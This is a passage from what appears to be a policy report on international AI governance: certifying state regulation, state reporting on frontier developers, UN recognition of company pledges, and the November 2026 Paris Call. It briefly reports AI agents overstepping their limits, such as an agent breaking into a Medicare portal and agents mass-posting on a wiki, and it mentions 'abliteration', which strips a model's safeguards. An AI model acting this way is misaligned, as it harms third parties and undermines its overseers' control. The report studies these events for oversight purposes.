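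A middle course would require governments to review frameworks but not to guarantee them. The authority would check each framework against the technical standard, ask the developer to justify its thresholds, and send the framework back if the reasons were inadequate. Other states could object if the authority never reviewed a framework or accepted one without thresholds, but an accident alone would not prove a breach.

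### Certifying the state's regulation

Someone also has to check whether the host state meets this duty. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states based on whether they had adopted the international standards in law and could reliably enforce them. The organisation would not certify companies or their models, because national regulators would continue to deal with those.

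The proposal draws on aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well states supervise their airlines and publishes the results. It cannot ground an aircraft, but national regulators use its standards. If the US aviation regulator finds that a country's supervision falls short of those standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. Ports can similarly detain or turn away ships from states that fail to meet international standards.

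Participating states would enforce the AI certificate through trade restrictions. They would refuse to import products whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified state, and could also refuse to export advanced chips and other inputs to uncertified states. In the stricter version of the proposal, a state would have to write these restrictions into its own law to be certified. Enforcement would then be automatic unless governments made an effort to avoid it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this version would be harder to launch and could collapse if a few large markets left.

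Their example of a national regime goes further than a duty to require safety frameworks. It would license frontier models, the companies that train them and large data centres. Data centres could not sell computing power to unlicensed developers, which would also help when a company trains its model abroad. For smaller states, the organisation could monitor companies at the government's request, but the government would still impose any penalties.

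Inspectors might also learn how to build the models they inspect, and rival governments could try to obtain those secrets through the organisation. Trager and colleagues would reduce this risk by having each government supervise its own companies, but they accept that some technical standards would require knowledge of the most advanced methods. A state might propose such a standard without explaining it, though other governments would then have less reason to agree.

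Trade pressure would work best on a state that wants to attract laboratories but depends on foreign customers. It would be much weaker against the United States. Companies around the world use American models to write software, answer customers and design products, and customs officers cannot tell which products were made with them. A government that applied the import rule literally would have to ban much of the software its economy uses. Trager and colleagues note that software is harder to control than physical goods, but the larger problem is that most countries could not bear the economic cost of enforcing the rule against the biggest host state.

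Belfield's variant would enforce the duty through access to chips, which are easier to count and trace. An International AI Agency would check national regulation, and a Secure Chips Agreement would bar states without a certified regime from importing the most advanced AI chips. Belfield takes the idea from nuclear non-proliferation and argues that the AI supply chain is even more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each sensitive good covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export controls, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

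A chip ban would affect a new host state before its developers had caught up, whereas an import ban affects it only once it has something to sell. But the case for a chip ban depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous amounts of computing. Belfield says it would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced that need or developers learned to spread training across many small sites. A ban would also have limited effect on the two largest host states. The United States controls much of the chip supply, and China has little reason to seek a certificate if the United States would withhold the best chips anyway for strategic reasons. Trager and colleagues similarly describe certification as necessary but probably not sufficient for a state to receive such exports.

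In September 2026 leaders from Europe, Australia, Canada, Kenya and elsewhere called for common requirements and asked UN members to consider a global institution that would set binding standards and carry out inspections (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). Neither the United States nor China had joined the appeal when cash.ch reported it. In November the European Parliament called for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation (The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*).

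### Paper laws, weak frameworks and frozen standards

Critics could object that governments would sign the agreement and then do little, and could cite the European AI treaty as an example. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that the lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls it "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mainly as a signal. Governments improve their reputation by signing, and until they ratify they have few obligations beyond not defeating the treaty's purpose. Even a state that passes the required law might give its regulator almost no staff or budget.

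Audits that test results as well as legislation would help with the second problem. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, examines whether a country has the right laws and whether they achieve eleven defined outcomes. It publicly lists countries with weak controls. Auditors of AI regulation could check how often the authority had examined a model or sent back a framework. Audits can also lead to help, as when experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went to Kyrgyzstan to train its officials after the aviation agency's 2016 audit.

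Audits cannot make a state join, and negotiations take time. The German campaign group AlgorithmWatch objected to the leaders' September appeal, arguing that companies would carry on unhindered during years of talks. It said the EU and the United States could already enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and make developers liable. This is a good reason to enforce those laws now, but enforcing them does not help with a laboratory in a country that has no such laws or does not apply them.

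A duty to require frameworks could also give weak ones official approval. A developer whose framework set very high thresholds could advertise that it complied with an international agreement, and a legislature could cite the agreement as a reason to go no further. Penalties for breaking a framework might encourage companies to promise less in it and keep other promises in a separate voluntary policy, as Anthropic did in California.

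The remedy is to set minimum contents that a company cannot remove and to state that governments may demand more. The authority could also confirm that it had received a framework without approving it, at least until it had completed a full review. These provisions would stop the emptiest frameworks. But a company could still choose a lenient threshold and defend it well, so some weak frameworks would gain official status unless governments agreed on limits of their own. A regulator could at least punish the company for breaking its promises, however modest.

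The last objection is that an agreement could fix today's ideas in place. In 2023 Trager and colleagues gave 10^24 operations as an example threshold for licensing models. The American state laws now start at 10^26, and better algorithms change what a developer can achieve with a given amount of computing. A treaty that named a figure, or a particular test for biological knowledge, could be out of date before enough states had ratified it.

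Shipping law offers a way to update standards faster. Under the main treaty on safety at sea, most technical amendments take effect automatically unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object in time. In aviation, a government that cannot follow a new standard may instead notify the aviation agency of the difference. An AI agreement could use either method for its technical standard and keep the basic duty in the main text.

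With automatic updates, governments accept rules they have not yet seen, and legislatures lose some control. Letting states block amendments according to their computing power, as shipping treaties do with tonnage, would reassure the largest host states, but it might allow the United States to stop an amendment alone. The aviation method would avoid that veto, but a state could then opt out of the standard its developers found most inconvenient.

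## Reports by states on their national developers

A government that will not commit to regulating its AI developers might still agree to report on them to other countries. Under state reporting, a government regularly reports on its frontier developers to an international body, or warns other states after an incident. Governments already report in this way on chemical plants, biological laboratories, arms sales and nuclear reactors. Some of these systems work well, while others receive reports from fewer than half of eligible states.

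### Owing information without owing regulation

A duty to report does not require a government to control its developers. If a host state's only developer had no safety framework, the state would still meet the duty by reporting that fact on time.

Governments would find a duty to report easier to accept because they would not have to agree on how much risk is too much. Legislatures would keep control of their own laws, and a handful of officials could write the report.

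A thorough report would still depend on a national law that requires companies to provide information, and passing one can take years. For example, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a 1993 treaty, governments declare what their private chemical plants produce. The treaty took effect in April 1997, but the United States Congress did not pass the law for collecting the data until October 1998, and the government did not declare its private plants until 2000. An AI agreement could give governments a year or two to pass such a law and accept reports based on public sources in the meantime.

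A periodic report shows other governments which developers a country has, which of them have frameworks, and what has changed since the last report. An incident notice lets governments protect themselves, so it has to arrive within hours or days, even if it contains little more than what happened and which computers are at risk.

### Why some systems get more reports than others

| System of periodic reports | Duty to report | Participation | Who examines the reports |
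|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Binding | Nearly all of the 193 parties have made a first declaration; about 80 have industrial plants open to inspection | International inspectors |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Binding | Nearly all of the roughly 80 parties at the time joined the 2017 review | The other parties |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Binding | 68% of parties, for 2024 | No formal review of each report |
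| Biological Weapons Convention | Disputed | 113 returns in 2024, from about 60% of parties | No formal review |
| UN Register of Conventional Arms | Voluntary | 37% of UN members | No formal review |

The chemical convention requires the most of its members, yet participation is very high. A company that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of certain chemicals with both civilian and military uses must tell its government, and the thresholds are lower for more dangerous chemicals. The government sends the figures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, whose inspectors visit some of the roughly 5,000 plants open to inspection. Each government must also name an authority to deal with its companies and pass laws that bind them. Members cannot sell some of the listed chemicals to non-members, which gave countries with a chemical industry a commercial reason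 to join.

Companies also needed to trust the inspectors with their secrets. The OPCW's deputy director-general called its confidentiality policy essential because the inspections are so intrusive (OPCW, *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, 2025).

The UN Register of Conventional Arms, which no state had to ratify, is the closest precedent for a system that a General Assembly resolution could create. The Assembly set up the Register in 1991 and encourages states to report their imports and exports of major weapons, according to *Government officials from over 30 countries join workshops about reporting* (2025) by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. UNODA runs the Register and hopes this openness will build trust and give early warning of a military build-up. By late 2023, 173 states had reported at least once, according to UNODA's *National Reports on Small Arms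 Exports* (2023).

Far fewer states report every year. In the early 2000s more than 100 did so in a typical year, but the United Nations (2024) put participation at only 37% of its members. Many governments trade few major weapons and see little point in returning a blank form. Others have political reasons not to report. China stopped reporting in 1998, after the United States included arms sales to Taiwan in its own report, and did not resume until 2007. Russia has opposed widening the Register, pointing out in a United Nations debate that others had used it to identify the scope of arms embargoes.

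A binding duty seems to produce more reports, though not from every state. The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT), adopted in 2013, requires annual reports on arms exports and imports. Of its 116 parties, 113 had to report in 2025, according to the Stimson Center (2025). But Control Arms' *Twelfth Conference of States Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty* (2026) found that only 68% of parties had reported on 2024 by the time its count closed. Part of the difference from the Register probably comes from who joined, since a state that dislikes openness can stay out of a treaty. The United States and Russia have both reported to the Register but are outside the ATT.

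Governments also report more readily when they can submit the same report to two bodies. In 2025, 41 of the 70 governments reporting under the ATT let its secretariat forward their report to the UN for the Register, according to the ATT Secretariat. Asking for reports less often may help too. The UN's voluntary programme on small arms collects reports every two years and received 100 in 2024, according to UNODA, compared with 70 to 80 a year for the Register.

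The Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty with 189 parties, has no inspectors. In 2022 its members decided to enlarge its support unit from three people to four, according to a background paper by the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025). Since 1987 governments have exchanged annual returns on matters such as laboratories, biodefence programmes and unusual outbreaks of disease. Shearer, Potter and colleagues explain in *BWC confidence-building measures* that governments originally called these returns "politically binding" and still disagree about whether they have to send them. Before 2021, no more than half of the parties sent returns in any year.

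The number of parties that had never sent a return fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025, the head of the support unit, Daniel Feakes, told a meeting that month, according to a United Nations (2025) transcript. The unit had launched a new website and trained people from 145 member states since 2022. This probably helped, because governments find the first return the hardest. But many officials who write the returns still have no legal power to demand information from others in their own country.

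The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, requires governments to report on the safety of their civil nuclear power plants, normally every three years, and to defend those reports to the other parties. The other parties send written questions, which officials answer before discussing the report in person at a closed meeting. The treaty has no penalties, but officials know that foreign experts who supervise similar reactors will notice a weak answer. Governments also shared an interest in taking part, because the 1986 Chernobyl accident had damaged public trust in nuclear power far beyond the Soviet Union.

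A reporting system for AI would need reports from only a few states. Six states host all twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments, and blank forms from the other 187 UN members would add little. A participation rate of 37% would be excellent if it included the United States and China, but nearly worthless otherwise. A resolution could invite both to report without asking either to join a treaty, and a meeting like the nuclear one would give their officials a reason to fill in the form properly.

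### Telling other states about an incident

The Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl explosion almost three days after it happened, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which now has more than 120 parties. Under the convention, the state where an accident happens must notify the countries at risk "forthwith" if radiation may cross a border at levels that matter for another country's safety. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident and add details as they become available. Each party must also name a contact point staffed around the clock.

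Governments joined readily because the duty requires almost nothing of them until there is an accident, so their membership does not show that they would report one. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists concluded that it had probably come from the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia, but Russia denied any accident there. The levels elsewhere in Europe were too low to endanger health, so the treaty may not have required a notice, but the state where the release happened makes that judgement first.

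Other countries would depend on the host state for news of AI incidents even more than they do for news of nuclear accidents. Foreign instruments can detect radioactive fallout, but an AI agent can enter a foreign network without anyone there noticing.

Drafters would also have to define "incident". *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, uses a definition that requires harm, such as injury, damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. Under that definition, a government would not have to report an AI agent that broke into a foreign network without doing damage.

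OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the episode fits neither category well. OpenAI had treated it as another case of misalignment, meaning behaviour that a model's developers did not intend, but then promised to publish a framework for disclosing such events.

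A list of reportable events would work better than a test of harm. Governments could agree to give notice whenever a frontier model enters computers in another state without permission or escapes the environment its developer confined it to. The list could also include the theft of a model's weights, since the thief might use them anywhere.

The agreement would need one deadline for developers and another for governments, because a host state cannot pass on what its developer has not told it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew of the breach four weeks before Australia did, and a deadline for governments alone might not have shortened that delay. A developer could have 24 hours to tell its government, which would then have another 24 hours to tell the affected state. The developer should also remain free to warn the victim directly.

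Companies' own policies would not reliably fill the gap. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found no published framework from Google DeepMind for reporting serious incidents. OpenAI described formal plans for responding to incidents, but a plan to handle an incident internally is not a promise to tell a foreign government about it.

### What companies already tell the OECD

Some companies already report to an international body without going through a government. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, published the Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary list of eleven actions for developers of advanced AI. According to the UK government (2024), the G7 then asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to find a way to monitor how companies applied the code. The OECD opened a questionnaire for companies in February 2025.

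By the end of November 2026 the OECD had published 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026 under its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Among the Seoul signatories, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both years, Amazon only in 2025 and Cohere only in 2026. Google probably reported in both years too, since the list has an unnamed American entry for each year. Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers are missing. The list does include a South Korean school, Fayston Preparatory School, and RATP, which runs the Paris metro. The framework is open to organisations that only use advanced AI as well as those that build it.

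The answers can be quite general. In OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the section on identifying risks describes the company's "High" and "Critical" thresholds but does not list the models that had reached them. Much of the rest describes testing methods and links to documents that OpenAI had already published. OpenAI answered only "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports, including those of other organisations, to identify risks.

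The OECD publishes the answers in full without verifying them, and it forbids companies to include confidential information. *G7 AI transparency reporting*, the OECD's analysis of the first 20 reports, found that their variety sometimes made them hard to compare. The participants strongly opposed any ranking, which they thought could penalise honesty. Several found the exercise useful internally because it made their technical, legal and executive staff talk to each other.

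A state's report would be more useful than the company's own only if officials added to it or checked it. If they merely forwarded the company's answers, other governments would get the same text later. Officials could name the developers that had not reported, compel them to answer, and mark which statements government experts had checked. The government would also be answerable to other states for a false entry. Ministry lawyers might cut details that a company would have published itself, so companies should keep reporting to the OECD as well.

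### A one-page report

The table shows what a yearly report might look like for an imaginary host state with two frontier developers, Alder and Birch. Alder has a safety framework and cooperates with the regulator, and Birch does neither.

| Entry | Alder | Birch | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published; revised in May | None | Public |
| Main change this year | Dropped its promise to halt development | None | Public |
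| Released models above a risk threshold | One, for biology | No thresholds set | Public |
| Largest training run | Above 10^26 operations | Probably above 10^26 operations | Legal power; the exact figure is a trade secret |
| Unreleased models above a risk threshold | One, for cyberattacks | Not known | Legal power; the test results are a security secret |
| Incidents | One: an agent entered a foreign server during a test | None known | Legal power, unless the company disclosed it |
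| Protection of model weights | Inspected in June; two faults, both repaired | Not inspected | Legal power; the nature of the faults is a security secret |
| What the regulator checked | All entries | Public documents only | The regulator |

Anyone could fill in the first three rows from the companies' websites, and METR already collects much of this information. An official version would still have some value, because Birch's government would itself have to report "None".

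The next four rows depend on legal powers. California's law provides some of these by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of internal risks. But the federal government would sign an international report, and California has no duty to share everything with the federal government, so the two would need an arrangement for sharing the information.

Birch's "None known" could mean that nothing happened or that nobody asked. The last row lets other governments tell which. Without it, a government that never questioned its developers would appear to have the safest ones.

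The report replaces each secret with less detailed information. Other states learn that Alder's training run passed 10^26 operations, but not its exact size, which would help rivals estimate its costs. They are also told that inspectors found two faults in Alder's security, without details of how a thief could have used them. A confidential annex could contain more detail, either for other governments or only for the staff of the international body.

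Governments would be tempted to move most of the report into that annex. According to Feakes, they made 65% of the biological weapons returns received by August 2025 available only to other parties. The ATT Secretariat counted 31% of arms trade reports as restricted and noted that the share was rising again. An AI agreement should therefore list the entries that a state must publish, beginning with the existence of each developer and its framework.

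### Whether anyone would read the reports

The biological weapons returns show how easily reports go unread. In a survey of about 60 participants at a 2024 workshop for the officials responsible for them, 29% said they never looked at other countries' returns and another 30% said they hardly ever did. Only 7% said they read them regularly. Shearer and colleagues point out that the convention also doesn't assign anyone to compile or analyse the returns.

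Yet 77% of survey respondents saw value in discussing the returns together. The parties have found it harder to agree on how to improve the system. In February 2026 they were still divided over whether a text on possible improvements should list past proposals, according to CBW Events (2026).

This problem would be much smaller for AI, because an official could read one-page reports from six host states in an afternoon. A small secretariat could compare them with the previous year's and point out any changes. Governments could then send written questions, as they do under the nuclear convention. Outside researchers could also help check the reports if they were public. Only 31 of the 104 biological weapons returns from 2023 were public, which limited how far independent experts could check them.

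### National champions and foreign rivals

Host states have an incentive to make their developers look safe, because leading laboratories bring in investment and may give a country a military advantage. In its reports, a government could leave out an incident, describe a vague policy as a safety framework, or claim that a model is not at the frontier.

Some omissions are easier to spot when two states report the same event. Exporters and importers both report to the arms Register, so a sale missing from one return may appear in the other. An AI agreement could similarly ask states with large data centres to report frontier training runs by foreign developers. If a company from the United Arab Emirates trained a frontier model in California, both governments would have to report it. This method would be good at finding omitted developers and training runs, but it would not reveal a test result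 that only the company and its government had seen. Other states would need inspectors or an insider to find that, and a government that chose reporting because it was a light duty would probably refuse inspectors.

Reporting could also help competitors. A laboratory that learned of a rival's unreleased model with strong hacking skills would know that such skills were achievable and might hurry to catch up. Developers often disclose that a model has reached a threshold when they release it, so the main risk comes from entries on unreleased models. The host state could delay those entries by six months, but other governments would then know nothing about the model while its developer was using it internally, the stage at which the Medicare breach happened. Incident notices could not be delayed, but they could include only the details about the model that the victim needed to repair the damage.

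The OPCW's experience suggests that companies will let an international body see trade secrets if it has strict rules for protecting them. But a chemical plant's secrets mostly interest other chemical companies. The United States and China treat advanced AI as a matter of military power, so they would probably withhold the most sensitive test results even if the rules were just as strict.

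## Recognition of company pledges by states and the UN

Recognition means that states or a UN body welcome, register or endorse a company's pledge. The pledge remains the company's own, and no government takes on a duty to control the company, which can still back out. A government that refuses to regulate its AI developers or report on them might therefore still vote for a text that welcomes their promises. The company gains a public endorsement, which states can withdraw if it breaks its word.

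### Four grades of recognition

Recognition of company pledges can range from a single sentence in a resolution to a system with audits and expulsions. The table shows what each level of recognition would mean for Alder, the imaginary developer that dropped its promise to halt development.

| Grade | What states or the UN do | What happens when Alder drops its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Welcoming resolution | The General Assembly praises the pledge and invites other companies to make it | Nothing formal, though critics can quote the resolution |
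| Public register | A UN office publishes each company's pledge and any later changes | Alder's entry shows what it changed and when |
| Conditional admission | A body admits companies that meet its conditions and removes those that stop meeting them | Alder loses its place and any benefits that depend on it |
| Joint text | States and companies sign one document, in which each makes promises | Alder has broken its word to governments too, but nothing else follows unless the text provides for it |

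The UN General Assembly could welcome a pledge and also ask the Secretariat to keep a register of such pledges, just as it requested a register of conventional arms. Resolutions bind the Secretariat, so the register would exist even if every company ignored the resolution.

A joint text carries more political weight than a register because heads of government sign it, but it may involve fewer checks than conditional admission. Companies can't vote in the General Assembly, so they would have to sign a joint text elsewhere, and the Assembly could endorse it afterwards.

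Recognition has an advantage over a treaty because a majority of the General Assembly could welcome a pledge by American or Chinese companies even if the United States and China voted against doing so.

### The Global Compact and its removals

The UN already admits companies to its Global Compact on certain conditions, and more than 20,000 take part. Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, launched the Compact in 2000 for companies willing to support a set of principles, now ten, on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. To join, a company sends the Secretary-General a letter from its chief executive, and it then reports on its progress every year. The General Assembly did not create the Compact but has since recognised it in resolutions on partnerships with business.

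A company that stops reporting to the UN Global Compact loses its membership. By early 2012 the Compact had removed more than 3,000 companies and had about 7,000 members. So a UN office can remove companies in large numbers without a diplomatic crisis. But nearly all of these companies were removed for failing to send in a report. The Compact can also remove a company over serious abuses, but it has rarely done so, and a member that behaved badly but reported on time usually kept its membership.

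The political scientists Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash compared members and non-members of the UN Global Compact among nearly 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010. Members improved on superficial measures of human rights and environmental conduct, but did worse than non-members on the more costly ones. The study gives little reason to think that membership improved companies' behaviour, though it does not prove that membership made it worse, because companies with poor records may have had more reason to join. The UN's Joint Inspection Unit warned in 2010 that the Compact's lack of proper entry criteria and monitoring put the UN's reputation at risk.

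If the Compact's rule had applied to the Seoul commitments, but required a published safety framework instead of an annual report, it would have removed eight of the twenty signatories by December 2025. This would have been a real improvement, since those companies faced no consequences. However, Cohere and Nvidia would have stayed despite having no capability thresholds. Anthropic would also have stayed after dropping its pledge to pause, because it still had a framework.

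### The climate register and the net-zero experts

In 2014 Peru's government and the UN climate secretariat opened an online register where companies, investors, cities and regions could list their climate promises. A year later, in the decision that accompanied the Paris Agreement, governments welcomed these groups' efforts and encouraged them to register. The register, now called the Global Climate Action Portal, has more than 30,000 participants.

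The register made promises easy to find but did much less to show whether participants had kept them, because the data came largely from what they chose to disclose, and they had promised different things by different dates. A register of AI pledges would be far smaller, but its entries would also be hard to compare. For instance, OpenAI and Google DeepMind measure the harm a model adds against different baselines.

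By 2021 many companies had promised to reach net zero, meaning they would remove as much greenhouse gas as they still emitted. In response, UN Secretary-General António Guterres promised to appoint experts to set standards for such claims. The group, chaired by the former Canadian environment minister Catherine McKenna, published its report, *Integrity Matters*, in November 2022. It recommended that companies claiming to be heading for net zero set short-term targets, report their progress every year and have outsiders verify the figures. They should not lobby against climate policy or invest in new supplies of fossil fuels. The group also urged governments to turn the voluntary standards into regulation, starting with large companies.

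This is a useful model for AI, because the experts judged the content of pledges without negotiating with the companies that made them. A similar group could say what a company's safety framework needs before the company may claim to be honouring the Seoul commitments. But the climate experts could not remove anyone from a list or stop a company from using the words "net zero".

Companies can also withdraw from a pledge when it becomes expensive or politically awkward. Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which the UN convened in 2021, promised to align their lending with climate goals. The six largest American banks left within about a month around the end of 2024, as Republican politicians attacked such alliances. The remaining members loosened their main target in 2025, and the alliance closed that October. AI companies face stronger competitive pressure than banks do, and the US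 government is hostile to much AI regulation.

### Diamonds and private security

The Kimberley Process shows how the General Assembly can support a scheme that others have built. In the 1990s, rebels in Angola and Sierra Leone paid for weapons with rough diamonds. In December 2000, the Assembly backed the idea of certifying diamonds from legitimate sources. Governments, the diamond industry and campaigners worked out the details. The scheme began in January 2003, and within months the Assembly adopted a resolution strongly supporting it. The Assembly has renewed its support regularly since.

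Participating governments certify each shipment of rough diamonds and forbid trade in them with countries outside the scheme. The diamond industry also promised that sellers would state on their invoices that their diamonds come from legitimate sources. About 60 participants, counting the EU as one, now cover nearly all world production.

Removing a member has worked at least once. In 2004 the Kimberley Process expelled the Republic of the Congo, which was exporting far more diamonds than it could account for, and readmitted it three years later after reforms. The threat mattered because a country outside the scheme can't legally sell its diamonds to members.

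The Kimberley Process has done worse with abuses its founders did not foresee. It defines conflict diamonds as those that rebels use to fund wars against legitimate governments. In 2008 Zimbabwe's security forces killed scores of miners, by some estimates about 200, in the Marange diamond fields. The process restricted exports from Marange but allowed them again in 2011, and the campaign group Global Witness, which had helped to start the scheme, left in protest. Participants decide by consensus and have never agreed on a definition that covers violence by governments. The scheme's effect on rebel funding is also hard to judge, since the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone had ended before it began.

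The lesson about definitions probably matters more for AI. If the Assembly had endorsed a list of severe risks in 2024, and companies had to agree to every change, a risk that appeared later might have stayed off the list for years. The trade ban would be hard to copy because a developer can sell access to a model abroad without sending anything through customs.

Private security is a closer match because it pairs a text for states with promises by companies. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross began talks on the rules for security companies in 2006. The subject became more urgent in September 2007, when guards from the American firm Blackwater killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Baghdad. Seventeen states, including the United States and China, agreed on the Montreux Document in September 2008. It lists the duties that states already have when they hire security companies,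 host their operations or are their home, and adds about 70 good practices, but it creates no new law. Switzerland then had it circulated at the UN.

Private security companies got their own international code of conduct in 2010, and more than 700 had signed it by September 2013. That month, governments, companies and campaign groups set up an association in Geneva to certify members, monitor them and handle complaints. Only about 135 companies joined at the start. Some of the others had probably gone out of business or expected no further contracts, but many were unwilling to let anyone check whether they followed the code they had signed.

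The association's members had a commercial reason to accept the checks. In 2013 the US State Department announced that it would require bidders for its main guard contract to be members. Switzerland passed a law requiring security companies that work abroad from Swiss territory to follow the code. Neither measure applied to firms that sold to other customers. Russia's Wagner Group, whose fighters committed some of the worst abuses of the following decade, never signed the code, and Russia never joined the Montreux Document.

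### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, French president Emmanuel Macron met about 50 politicians, company executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a joint text for states, companies and civil society groups. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the meeting followed up on talks between leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June.

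The French presidency presented the declaration as the first to bring together commitments by companies for an international response to the risks of advanced models. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, unless it means that this was the first such document signed by both governments and AI companies. Even joint signing has a precedent outside AI safety in the Christchurch Call of 2019, which Macron also helped to launch and in which governments and technology companies promised to act against terrorist content online.

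The opening of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the Seoul commitments among several efforts that "have laid the groundwork for concrete cooperation". This recognition is weak because the signatories acknowledge that the companies made promises but do not welcome them or ask anyone to keep them. The same list includes a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", apparently the September appeal by leaders of more than twenty countries. France had not signed that appeal, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported.

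#### Who promises what

The promises vary considerably in strength from line to line. The table follows the full text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

| Who | Subject | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| All signatories | A common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | "are committed to establishing" |
| All signatories | Publishing evaluation results that are not sensitive, in a standard format | "agree" |
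| All signatories | Compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | "commit to ensure" |
| All signatories | Better reporting of serious cyber incidents and losses of control | "recognize the value" |
| Governments | Clear legal responsibility for large-scale damage, including across borders | "recognize the need" |
| Governments | Safe, confidential channels for whistleblowers | "commit to offer" |
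| Frontier developers | Disclosure of what models can do, their limits and known risks | "commit" |
| Frontier developers | Support for independent evaluation | "commit", but only "where appropriate" |
| Frontier developers | Mechanisms to shut down models, including during training and internal use | "commit" |
| Frontier developers | People removing a model's safeguards | "acknowledge the risk" |
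| Frontier developers | Internal governance with independent oversight | "committed to working on" |

News reports made some of this sound firmer than it is. ABC Color wrote that policymakers had committed to clarifying who is responsible for large-scale damage, but in the text they only recognise the need to do so. On incident reporting, the signatories will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

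The promise to build shutdown mechanisms is the most concrete one, and it goes beyond Seoul by expressly covering training and internal use. This coverage matters because OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal during an internal test. But the Paris text does not mention thresholds, and it has no equivalent of the promise in Seoul paragraph IV to hold back a dangerous model. If the developer in the earlier example released a model above its own limit for help with biological weapons, it would have to disclose the known risks and be able to turn the model off, but its Paris promises as a developer would not oblige it to do so.

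The switch also covers only operations the developer controls. A company that publishes its model's weights cannot shut down the copies on other people's computers. The text mentions "abliteration", a technique that removes a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Developers accept that this is a risk but promise nothing specific about it.

The clause on national standards could matter most. All signatories commit to "strict compliance", under the oversight of competent national authorities, with rigorous safety standards that those authorities have established or recognised. If the authorities in a developer's country adopted a standard with a limit on biological risk, releasing a model above that limit would break the developer's Paris promise as well as any national rule. Where no national authority has adopted such a standard, the clause has little to apply to, so its value depends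 on governments taking some of the steps needed to turn company commitments into state obligations.

#### Who signed and who stayed out

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia) and four civil society groups, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero.

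The Dutch government's page instead lists nine states and nine companies, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitting Sakana AI. The nine states are France and the eight countries whose leaders ABC Color reported as attending, so the page probably lists participants as signatories. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for closer cooperation but did not sign the final document, as Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*. The wording also differs between versions, with the French and Dutch texts including "verification" among the areas where participants want immediate results and the Canadian text omitting it.

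Only five of the ten companies had signed the Seoul commitments: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Most of the other five are not at the frontier. Synthesia, for example, makes videos with artificial presenters, and Black Forest Labs is known for image models. The strongest company promises apply to "developers of frontier models", a term the text does not define, so some of the ten may have committed to very little.

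The United States did not sign the Paris Call, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part. Google, Meta and China did not sign either (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Three Chinese companies had signed at Seoul or soon after, but none signed in Paris, and neither did xAI or any company from South Korea or the United Arab Emirates. Of the six states where Seoul signatories are based, only Canada and France joined. The European Union, which has the strictest law on these models, had no official representative among the participants, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

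Japan's explanation suggests that making a text non-binding isn't enough to get states to sign it. Its chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said that no particular approach should be prejudged at this stage, according to Elbalad's *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Governments evidently expect a voluntary text to shape later rules.

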